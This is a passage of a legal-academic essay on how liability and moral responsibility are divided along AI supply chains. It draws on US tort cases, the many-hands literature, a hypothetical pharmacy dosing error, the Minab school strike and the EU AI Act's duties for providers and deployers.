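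Whether reliance was reasonable depends on three groups of facts, which the court took from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. The first is the gravity of the risk, meaning how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. A supplier of something extremely dangerous may have to ask what the buyer does about warnings. The second is how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on. This depends on its knowledge, its reputation for care, its ability to reach users and any financial reason to stay silent, since a frightening label can reduce sales. The third is whether the supplier could have warned users directly and effectively. For example, a firm that ships chemicals by tank truck has little control over the labels other companies put on their bottles.

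The buyer's own legal duty to warn also helps the supplier. The court quoted the *Restatement*'s observation that modern life would be intolerable if nobody could rely on others to do what they normally do, especially when it is their duty. This is very close to the German reasoning about traffic and operating theatres and has a similar limit, because a supplier may not ignore facts it knows that point to a substantial risk of the warning not being passed on.

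The court described an earlier California case that a supplier had won. A maker of ski bindings knew that its bindings did not release properly with certain untreated plastic boots. It told a ski rental shop about the problem and how to recognise and treat the boots, but did not warn individual skiers. When a skier fell and the bindings failed to release, an appeal court accepted that the maker had done enough, because it had no effective way of reaching the skiers and the shop had its own duty to them.

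Special Electric had a much weaker case. It had never asked the jury to consider the defence, and had arguably lost the right to raise it. The evidence conflicted on whether it had consistently warned Johns-Manville, and a plant supervisor remembered no warning labels on the crocidolite bags until the early 1980s. Johns-Manville knew about asbestos and ran its own mine, but nothing showed that it knew how much worse crocidolite was. At least one Special Electric salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other kinds. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn people like Webb. If it had, a jury could have found this unreasonable, because a former employee testified that Johns-Manville had not warned its own workers before the mid-1970s. The Supreme Court of California therefore let the jury's verdict stand.

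All seven judges agreed on the result, but Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye and one colleague objected to the words "should have been aware". She argued that warning a direct customer is almost no burden, so there is no good reason to let a supplier guess what its customer knows. If the supplier may assume that the buyer knows, the buyer may assume the same about the next firm, and so on down the chain, with no one giving a warning. She also doubted that raw-material suppliers are still as cut off from end users as the majority supposed, given modern information technology. Both objections seem stronger for AI than for asbestos. A developer can send a list of known faults to every business customer in an afternoon, and it would be odd to excuse it because those customers employ engineers.

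Under the related learned-intermediary rule, a manufacturer of prescription medicines or medical devices normally meets its duty to warn by informing the prescribing doctor, who decides what to tell the patient. This rule favours suppliers more than *Webb* does, because they don't have to prove in each case that relying on the particular doctor was sensible. It depends on the doctor knowing the patient, choosing the treatment and standing between the manufacturer and the person at risk. A pharmacist who checks the assistant's answer before passing it on has a similar role, but nobody does when a parent reads the dose in C's app.

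If the professional is the user, another defence may apply. In a case the court discussed in *Webb*, the maker of air-conditioning equipment did not have to warn a certified technician about a gas whose dangers were common knowledge in the trade. By the same reasoning, nobody would have to tell a pharmacist that syrups come in different strengths. But pharmacists may not know that a language model tends to answer even when the strength is missing.

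### Parts that become dangerous together

So far the danger has been in the supplier's own material. Things are different if a sound part becomes dangerous in someone else's product. American courts generally hold a component supplier, a maker of a part that someone else builds into a finished product, liable in two situations:

- The part itself was defective and caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

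Outside these situations, the firm that builds the finished product is responsible for the product's design. As the Supreme Court of California explained in *Webb*, a parts maker cannot reasonably follow every product that might contain its parts. If a sophisticated buyer chooses a part that is unsuitable for the buyer's special purpose, the seller need not warn anyone.

A version of this rule for raw materials protected a company that supplied silicone compounds for breast implants, even though it knew what the implant maker was using them for. A California appeal court held that such a supplier owes consumers no duty if the material is not inherently dangerous, the supplier sells it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer, manufacturing changes it substantially, and the supplier plays only a limited part in creating the finished product. Special Electric could not use this version because asbestos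 is inherently dangerous.

In *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered whether manufacturers must warn about dangerous parts that others add to their products. Several manufacturers had supplied the Navy with equipment, such as pumps and turbines, that needed asbestos insulation or parts to work. They delivered much of it without the asbestos, which the Navy added afterwards. Two sailors later developed cancer. The manufacturers said they had no duty to warn about asbestos that others had made and installed. A lower court had instead required a warning whenever a manufacturer could foresee that its product would be used with a dangerous part.

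The Supreme Court rejected both positions. It held that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires the other part, if it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and if it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. A product can require a part because the manufacturer has told the buyer to add it, or because the product would be useless without it. Justice Gorsuch and two colleagues dissented and would have left the warning to those who made or added the asbestos.

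*DeVries* is a maritime-law decision, so state courts need not follow it in ordinary cases. It is still the nearest American counterpart to the German rule on combined risks, but it is narrower. The German court expected each doctor to find out what the other was planning. Under *DeVries*, a pump maker has to warn about a dangerous addition only if its own product needs that addition, and it is not enough that the addition was foreseeable.

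### Google and the chatbot

The component rules came up in an early American lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after months of intensive use of Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's operator, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google. The founders had worked on the language model LaMDA at Google before starting Character Technologies, and Google later sold the company cloud computing.

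In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the claims against Google, which had argued that it neither made nor distributed the app. Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the model underlying the app, and had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to its design.

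The judge also found enough in the complaint to suggest that Google had substantially participated in the integration. Garcia alleged that the app could not have existed without the specialised processors that Google provided. The judge contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with the car's manufacturer, and the court had not regarded that as substantial participation. The contrast is not entirely convincing, because a car needs seats as much as a chatbot needs processors, and renting out computing power is quite different from helping to design an app. In a different part of the order, on whether Google had aided and abetted wrongdoing, the judge stressed that Google tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. That seems a better reason for treating Google as more than a company that rents out computing power.

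In the same order, the judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. The judge also accepted that the defendants could owe a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

These were rulings on the pleadings, the written claims that begin a lawsuit. At that stage a judge must assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they amount to a plausible claim. Nobody ever proved in court what Google contributed. In January 2026 the parties told the judge that they had agreed "in principle" to settle (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The agreement covered Google, Character Technologies and the founders, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy,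 *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The judge dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or, for good cause, reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). *Garcia* therefore shows that a component claim against an upstream company can survive a first challenge, but it does not establish that Google was liable.

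### Should negligence govern base models?

The cases above mix negligence with strict product liability. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, *Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026) argues that those who develop and release base models should be liable mainly for negligence.

One reason is that negligence is flexible. The same model can be a chatbot, a programming tool or an agent in almost any trade, and negligence applies to all of these uses because it depends on a party's conduct. Product liability applies less readily when a developer lets thieves copy a model, publishes its parameters for free, or uses it only inside the company, since there may be no sale and no consumer. Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. A base model may help millions of people in ways that earn the developer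 nothing. If the developer has to pay for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit, it may hold back a model that would have done more good than harm.

Scholars who favour strict liability reply that, under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the victims bear the cost. The developer also has little financial reason to release fewer models or to release them more slowly, because courts usually examine how carefully somebody acted, not how often. Ramakrishnan's article cites Renee Henson, who defends strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI, and Gabriel Weil, who would combine strict liability with punitive damages.

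Carelessness is also hard to prove, because an injured person may know what the model did but not which training decision was careless. Ramakrishnan proposes borrowing a malfunction doctrine from product liability. The claimant could then put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model acted in a way that closely resembles an intentional wrong or a crime, or clearly fell short of the safety people may legitimately expect. Ramakrishnan also proposes extending the developer's duty to economic and emotional harm if the model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer.

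The malfunction doctrine would help a claimant more against a company that does everything itself than against a chain of companies. The double dose in the pharmacy example is plainly a malfunction in the ordinary sense, but a jury could infer little from it about whether A, B or C was careless. If courts held A liable simply because the model was A's, they would be returning to something like strict liability. If they allowed juries to infer carelessness by all three, each company would have to produce evidence of its own care. That might be fair, since the companies hold the records, but a court would have to say so openly.

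Ramakrishnan concedes that liability can backfire, whichever rule applies. A developer that investigates a risk and records its findings creates evidence against itself, so the threat of lawsuits may discourage research that everyone else depends on. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation before release, with officials or neutral experts making sure that developers look for risks. The objection applies to the rule in *Webb*, which requires a supplier to warn of risks it knows or could know about. Including risks it "could know" about is meant to stop a supplier from benefiting by not looking. With a base model, though, a court would struggle to say which faults the developer could have found, because there are countless tasks it might have tested.

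### A shield for developers that disclose

US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over errors that occur when learned professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use AI to serve clients. In return, a developer would have to publish documents describing how the model works, what it is for and where it fails, and keep them up to date. The developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly or committed deliberate misconduct. The professional would remain responsible for using the tool with proper care.

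The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

The idea is close to the learned-intermediary rule, with the professional in the doctor's place and the published documents as the warning. Unlike under *Webb*, the developer would not need to show that relying on the professional was reasonable in the circumstances. This makes sense if the professional can judge the tool from its documents, which is doubtful in a long chain. A's documents would describe A's model, but the pharmacist at C's counter uses a version that B has trained further, and may never have heard of A. The shield would also not apply when the parent asks C's app at home, because no professional is involved.

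### *Webb* applied to developer A

Suppose the child's family sues A in California for failing to warn, and the court treats the model as a product. A's tests had shown that the model tends to answer questions even when a detail is missing from them, and A told nobody. Could A argue in its defense that it relied on B?

A's first obstacle is that it gave no warning, so it must show that it knew B was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. B works with language models every day and knows that they make mistakes, but it may not know about the habit that A found in its tests. Johns-Manville likewise knew that asbestos was dangerous, but this did not help Special Electric, because Johns-Manville was not shown to know about the particular way in which crocidolite was worse. A's position would be stronger if the habit were well known among firms that adapt such models, but A would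 then find it hard to explain why it had not mentioned it.

A would also need evidence that it actually relied on B. A contract obliging B to test for medical errors and tell its customers about the model's limits would help, but a standard term saying that customers use the model at their own risk would show only that A hoped to avoid liability.

Whether that reliance was reasonable would be open to argument. The harm could be grave, because the users include parents of small children. B has its own duty to be careful, which helps A, but B also has a commercial reason not to tell a pharmacy chain that the assistant may guess. A cannot easily speak to the parents, but unlike the asbestos broker, it can reduce the danger for everyone at once by training the model to ask for missing details. If B's assistant runs on A's servers, A may also be able to see that people are asking the assistant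 about doses.

On these facts, A would probably fail at the first step. A could have avoided this by plainly telling B that the model often answers dosing questions without asking for the strength, and that B should test for this and tell its customers. If A had done so, and had seen no sign that B would ignore the message, both parts of *Webb* might well have been satisfied.

A could still be liable in another way under the component rules. The family could argue that the habit is a defect in the model itself, and a warning to B does not necessarily defeat a design-defect claim. If A had also run the fine-tuning and helped B plan it, the family could add that A substantially participated in the integration, and their facts would be stronger than Garcia's were against Google. But A would have a good defense to any claim that it should have warned about B's dialogues. A general-purpose model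 does not require pharmacy dialogues from shops with only one strength of syrup, so the first element of *DeVries* is missing.

B would then have to pass the same test in relation to C. B never recorded which products its dialogues covered, so it had no specific warning to give. C knew what it stocked, but could not have worked out from that what B's data was missing.

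## How responsibility goes missing among many hands

The family in the pharmacy example may find that every company excuses itself by saying it relied on another. Those excuses were weak on the facts so far, but in another case they might all be good. The many hands problem is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for harm to which many people contributed.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official by whether their conduct helped cause the result and whether they acted knowingly and freely. He rejected the common answers of blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing, or blaming the whole group, including any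 official who objected. He was also sceptical of the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing anyway.

Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) applied the idea to computing and described four barriers to accountability. One of its examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The first barrier is many hands, since programmers, managers, manufacturers and hospitals all contribute to such a system. The second is treating bugs as inevitable and therefore as nobody's fault. The third is blaming the computer. The fourth is ownership without liability, where a company claims every right in its software but disclaims responsibility for what the software does.

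In *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), Mark Bovens observed that the more people in a large organisation share responsibility for something, the smaller each person's share seems, until nobody feels answerable. He distinguished answering for harm afterwards from taking responsibility beforehand, and argued that employees will do the second only if their organisation lets them object without ruining their careers.

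*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart, 2015) separates several senses of responsibility. B might be responsible for the overdose in the sense that it caused it, had the task of testing, owes the family an explanation, deserves blame, or has to pay. A company may be responsible in one sense but not another. For example, it may have to pay without deserving blame, or owe an explanation that turns out to clear it. In the book's strict sense, the problem of many hands arises when a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is.

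That is different from not knowing who is to blame. If one of B's engineers deleted a warning and B kept no record, somebody is at fault and better records would identify them. But sometimes even a perfect record would show that everyone behaved acceptably.

### Three conditions and a missing test

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees set out formal conditions for individual responsibility in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012). A person is responsible for an outcome only if all three hold:

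1. Agency: the person can form intentions, plan, and tell right from wrong.
2. Causal contribution: what the person did, or failed to do, was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome.
3. Avoidance opportunity: the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

The second condition is broader than asking whether the harm would have happened without a given person's action. If three people push a car off a cliff and any two would have been enough, the car would still have gone over if one of them hadn't pushed. But each push was a necessary part of a pair that could have moved the car, so all three people contributed.

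Now suppose that A, B and C could each test the assistant on every strength of syrup. The test costs £2,000 and would reveal the fault. Launching the assistant untested carries a 10 per cent chance of harm worth £500,000, an expected loss of £50,000. The companies have worked together for years, and each has seen the other two run this test on 19 products out of 20. As far as any one company can tell, the chance that both others will skip it is 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 400, so its own test would save an expected £125, much less than the test costs. Each company leaves the test to the other two, so the fault goes unfound and a child gets a double dose.

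If companies can be agents at all, these three are. Each also contributed causally, because a test by any one of them would have stopped the fault. But none meets the third condition, a *reasonable* opportunity to avoid the harm, because each was able to run the test but, given what it knew, had no good reason to. If the condition required only an opportunity, all three would be responsible and there would be no gap.

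The example depends on rather special assumptions, one of which is that the partners' lapses are independent. If B and C take their test plans from the same source, they may skip the same tests, and the chance that both do so could be as high as 1 in 20. A's own test would then save £2,500 and be worth running. Shared weaknesses are likely when everyone builds on one model. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, points out that a systematic flaw in a model reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream catches it.

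The companies must also fail to notice that they are all doing the same sum. Once A suspects that B and C are relying on A, their record of 19 tests in 20 is a poor guide. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this kind of situation, where one volunteer is enough for everybody, in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose each company would bear the whole loss, and skips the test with probability *q*. It has no reason to prefer testing or skipping when

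*q*² × £50,000 = £2,000,

so *q* is 0.2, and the chance that nobody tests is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. With two companies the chance would be 0.16 per cent, and with ten about 2.8 per cent. More hands make it likelier that nobody does the job, even when all of them know exactly what is going on.

### What developers regard as their job

Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, returned to the four barriers in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a conceptual paper with no new data. They argue that machine learning has strengthened the barriers, because developers now combine datasets, toolkits and trained models that other people made. Blaming bugs has also become more tempting, because people expect a statistical model to be wrong sometimes, and a developer can present a harmful mistake as part of the normal error rate.

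*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) questions whether Thompson's original account of many hands fits AI. The officials Thompson described worked for one government, while the companies in an AI supply chain may share no project and may never have heard of each other. They are connected mostly by data and online services. Each company has what the paper calls an accountability horizon, beyond which it cannot see who else is contributing. This paper is also a conceptual analysis, so it explains why responsibility might go missing but does not measure how often it does.

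For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, open-source projects and universities about the questions in published guidelines for responsible AI. The engineers often thought these questions lay outside their responsibility or their power to act. Many thought possible harms were for the next or previous person in the chain to deal with. Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts so that nobody has to understand the whole. They consider it impossible for every engineer to foresee everything, and suggest starting from the relationships and obligations each engineer actually has.

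Twenty-seven interviews can show how engineers reason but not how common that reasoning is. A preprint of the study was out by September 2022, two months before ChatGPT launched, so the interviews are weak evidence about companies that build on today's large models.

*Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that, drawing on interviews with 71 practitioners involved in producing and using large language models. Trust often went wrong where one party's work met another's, because people knew too little about the chain or had too little power to question a partner. An engineer without that power may rely on a supplier because they have no way to insist on a check, not because they have judged the supplier to be careful. Neither study followed a product through to an accident, so neither shows how much harm this kind of trust causes.

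### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an attack destroyed a primary school in Minab. The conflict monitor Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or under, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The building once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base beside it but had been a school for over a decade.

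US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, planned strikes with the Maven Smart System. The software company Palantir built Maven and integrated Claude, a language model from the AI developer Anthropic, into it. The case therefore involves a model developer, an integrator and a military user.

The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that an internal military investigation, like the public evidence, pointed to US responsibility. President Trump nevertheless said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July, members of Congress called for the Pentagon to release the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Lawmakers say that Central Command has had a first version of the report since April, according to the broadcaster KEYT. Newsweek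 reported in November, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the Pentagon had still not released the report.

Anonymous officials have given a fairly consistent account of how the school became a target. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. But the tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to Los Angeles Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets did not know it was a school. There was an optional procedure for checking the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone started it.

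AI's role in the strike is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who said that the compound would have come from a target list the military had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. It describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents. Officials told The New York Times that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. But The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) describes Maven as using Claude and other AI tools to generate and rank targets.

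In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review. They listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, according to Erfan's (2026) summary of the report, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. That headline, from a newsletter hostile to the administration, makes one of four contributing factors sound like the whole cause. The title of a French summary, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, similarly presents Palantir's AI as the cause. The officials' two accounts may be compatible, since the school could have been on an old list that no AI produced, and reliance on AI could later have reduced the time people spent checking that list.

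Each party has said something about what it knew:

- **Anthropic.** Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company had no access to the details and did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He also said he thought the military had obeyed the principle that "a human makes the final decision". As The Next Web objects, he could hardly know the second thing without knowing the first.
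- **Palantir.** The company says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, had said in March that AI made the campaign "substantially more productive", in an interview that Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) quotes.
- **The military.** It had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, an official told the Associated Press. The same official's account suggests that the knowledge needed to prevent the strike had been in its files for years.

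Palantir can take credit for the campaign's speed without being to blame for this strike. But if its product lets an army choose targets faster, the company has reason to ask whether the army can still check them properly. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about 42 an hour. That pace makes "a human decides" a weak assurance for Anthropic to rely on, though it does not prove that the reviews were superficial. Several teams may have worked at once, and staff may have examined many of the targets long before the war.

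The main problem in the Minab case is not knowing who did it. Somebody probably had a reasonable opportunity to prevent the strike, because public information and newer satellite images showed a school, and even a search of Iranian business listings found it. Wes Bryant, who worked in a Pentagon office for protecting civilians, told the Associated Press that colleagues knew the list of protected sites was out of date. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts then stopped the office's work on updating it. For Anthropic and Palantir, the condition in doubt is causal contribution, because nobody outside the investigation can say whether Claude or Maven affected the choice of this building.

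### Four replies

Some philosophers would hold the group responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation with settled ways of forming judgments and acting on them can itself be an agent. The US military fits that description, so it can owe an explanation for Minab even if no single officer deserves much blame. A chain of companies does not fit it well, because A, B and C have no common procedure for making decisions. But Virginia Held argues in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) that even strangers can be to blame for failing to organise themselves when it is obvious that they should. That seems right for the syrup, since the three companies could have agreed who would run the test.

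Another response is to hold someone liable without proof of fault. Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for consumer software and for software that can do great damage. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes strict criminal liability for some harms involving AI agents, including for people who use an agent despite commonly known risks. Krook is responding to what the philosopher Andreas Matthias in 2004 called a responsibility gap, where a learning machine behaves in ways its manufacturer could neither foresee nor control. Strict liability would compensate the syrup victim's family, especially if combined with joint liability, which can require any one liable company to pay the whole loss. But compensation settles only one of the senses of responsibility that van de Poel and colleagues distinguish. It doesn't establish who should have acted differently, and criminal punishment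 without fault is much harder to defend than compensation without fault.

Strict liability is not always available either. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed claims over an Iranian airliner that a US warship shot down in 1988, including claims against makers of the ship's air defence system. The families in Minab would face the same obstacle in an American court.

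Assigning roles in advance is more promising. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Brown (2023) wants regulators to give each party distinct duties that match its power and resources. In the missing test example, one line in a contract giving the job to B would have been enough. Brown also wants information to travel in both directions, so that a deployer learns how a supplier built the system and can report a fault to whoever is best placed to fix it. Minab shows why this matters. The military's analysts, target developers and reviewers all had their own jobs, but the analyst's note never reached the people who needed it.

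Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the problem is exaggerated, because people already have ways of demanding explanations and assigning responsibility when technology is involved. Singhal also distrusts claims that a model "went rogue", since people chose its data, wrote its principles and set its limits. These arguments are convincing for most real accidents. A developer may be unable to predict a particular answer but still know, as A did, that its model tends to guess. The arguments are less convincing for the missing test, because everyone involved can demand an explanation from the others and everyone can give a good one.

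### Whether reliance is the cure or the cause

A party that justifiably relies on another is not negligent. Such a party fails to meet Braham and van Hees's third condition for moral responsibility, which is having had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing to the outcome. If everyone in the chain justifiably relies on someone else, nobody is to blame, and this gap in responsibility results from the principle that justified reliance is not negligent.

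The German version lets a party rely only on someone with a separate task. If the syrup test was the job of all three companies, as the liver tests in the halothane case were the job of both doctors, all three were at fault, however good their partners' record. If the test was nobody's job, no company had a partner it could rely on to do it. If the danger came from combining contributions that were each sound, each company had to tell the others what it was planning. Most of the engineers' reasoning in Widder and Nafus would also fail under this rule, because an engineer can't rely on "the next person will deal with it" without knowing that the next person has agreed to.

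The principle can fail when knowledge is spread along a long chain. It withdraws protection from a party that sees a concrete sign of error, but it judges each party by what that party knew or should have noticed, and several people may each hold a doubt too small to count. At Minab, one analyst had noticed changes to a building. People in another office knew that the list of protected sites was old. Those preparing the strike had satellite images that were seven years out of date, according to the New York Times report that The Decoder cites. Each fact might have seemed routine on its own, but anyone who knew all three would have had a strong reason to look for a newer photograph. A rule that excuses people for what they did not know therefore needs to include a duty to pass on doubts, even those that seem too minor to stop the work.

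## Duties fixed by statute and the sharing of losses

Companies usually learn their duties from case law only after an accident, when a judge reviews what happened. The European Union and some American states have begun to set out in advance what each party in an AI supply chain must do and what it must tell the others. Separate rules determine who compensates an injured person and how the liable parties divide the loss, so a company can meet every duty that a regulator enforces and still owe compensation.

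### The division of work in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has three main roles. A model provider puts a general-purpose model on the market, a system provider builds an application and decides what it is for, and a deployer uses that application in its work. In the pharmacy example, these are A, B and C. The parent at home has no duties under the Act. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) justifies the division mainly by what each party controls and can foresee.

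Many of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the dates for general-purpose models.

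| Duties | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Documents about a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Since 2 August 2025; models marketed before then have until 2 August 2027 |
| Fines by the European Commission for breaches of Article 53 | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Duties of deployers and suppliers (Articles 25 and 26) for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for safety-related AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

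B's assistant probably belongs in the last row, because software that calculates doses for individual patients usually counts as a medical device in the EU. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date, in this case in 2028, has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards or if public authorities are meant to use it. If B launches the assistant in 2027 and doesn't change its design, Articles 25 and 26 may never apply to it.

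Article 53 applies already. The text in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires A to keep two sets of documents. One is for the authorities, who can ask to see it, and includes how A tested the model and what the tests found. The other is for companies like B that intend to build the model into a system. It must give them a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties, though A may protect its trade secrets. (Many open-weight models are exempt from both sets.)

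Only the authorities' set has to include test results. The minimum contents of B's set, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* reproduces, include a general description of the model, its licence, input formats and information on training data, but not a list of known faults. Still, A could hardly give B a good understanding of the model's limits without disclosing a recurring behaviour it had seen in its own tests. If A left it out, B could use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened in July.

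C has no right to see either set. For a high-risk system, it gets B's instructions for use, and Article 26 builds the deployer's duties around them. C must follow the instructions and put competent, trained people with enough authority in charge of oversight, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Teichmann adds that deployers must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it poses a risk. An employer must also tell its workers before introducing such a system at work, as the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out.

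### How a customer becomes a provider

These roles can shift. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways in which a deployer, distributor or other third party takes on all the duties of a provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
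- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the new purpose makes it so.

A pharmacy chain could easily do one of these by accident. If C puts B's assistant into its app under its own brand, C becomes the provider unless its contract with B leaves the duties with B. If C instead set a general chatbot to answer dosing questions, it would change the chatbot's purpose. Fine-tuning a general-purpose model is a separate matter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it makes the fine-tuner the provider of a new model only in exceptional cases, and the main test is how much computing power the change took.

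When one of the three events occurs, the original provider stops being the provider of that system but has to help its successor. Since the July amendments, Article 25 has specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of use might therefore be enough to remove the duty to disclose known faults. That sentence does at least warn the customer, and after reading it, C could hardly claim that it had trusted the chatbot's maker to make the product safe for dosing.

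Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool, service or component. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amendments added AI models to this list by name and made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The sentence that excuses an original provider from helping its successor does not affect this duty.

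The Act largely leaves the content of these agreements to the parties. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper written shortly before the amendments became law, expects problems where companies that depend on each other's technology have no contract with each other. Many companies reach a model through a cloud service, so they have a contract with the cloud company but none with the model's developer. A firm that builds on Microsoft's Copilot depends on an OpenAI model that Microsoft itself may not have full information about. Schnurr also worries that suppliers who find the duty vague or excessive will refuse to serve high-risk customers, and medicine is one of the fields that would lose most. The paper recommends flexible principles with worked examples. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms. EOC's *Supporting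 the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists responsibilities along the value chain among the topics of the Commission's planned guidelines.

### What the documents entitle a party to assume

Even if A sends B everything that Article 53 requires, the Act does not settle whether B may rely on A's model. That depends on the ordinary rules on reliance.

If the documents mention that the model answers questions even when details are missing, B has a concrete sign of danger and must test for it. The warning helps A more than B, because it supplies what A lacked under the Californian test in *Webb*. B is in a stronger position if the documents don't mention this behaviour. A had a legal duty to describe the model's limits, so B may ordinarily assume that A has disclosed the serious general faults it knows about. B may not assume that A has checked the model for use in pharmacies,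 since that was never A's task.

Nobody has to approve A's documents before B receives them, which makes them weaker than the certificates that De Snaijer proposed for surgical robots. A company that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard formally recognised by the EU, is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, only one had appeared, on quality management. Following the voluntary code of practice for model providers creates no such presumption. Even where the presumption applies, it concerns compliance with the Act and does not prove that a company took reasonable care of a particular child.

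The same goes for C when it follows B's instructions. If those instructions require staff to enter the name and strength of each product, and C trains its staff to do so, C has good evidence that it took care. However, Article 26 expressly leaves a deployer's duties under other laws in place. A pharmacist who notices a doubtful dose cannot dispense it just because the manual did not mention the problem.

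### Who pays under the new Product Liability Directive

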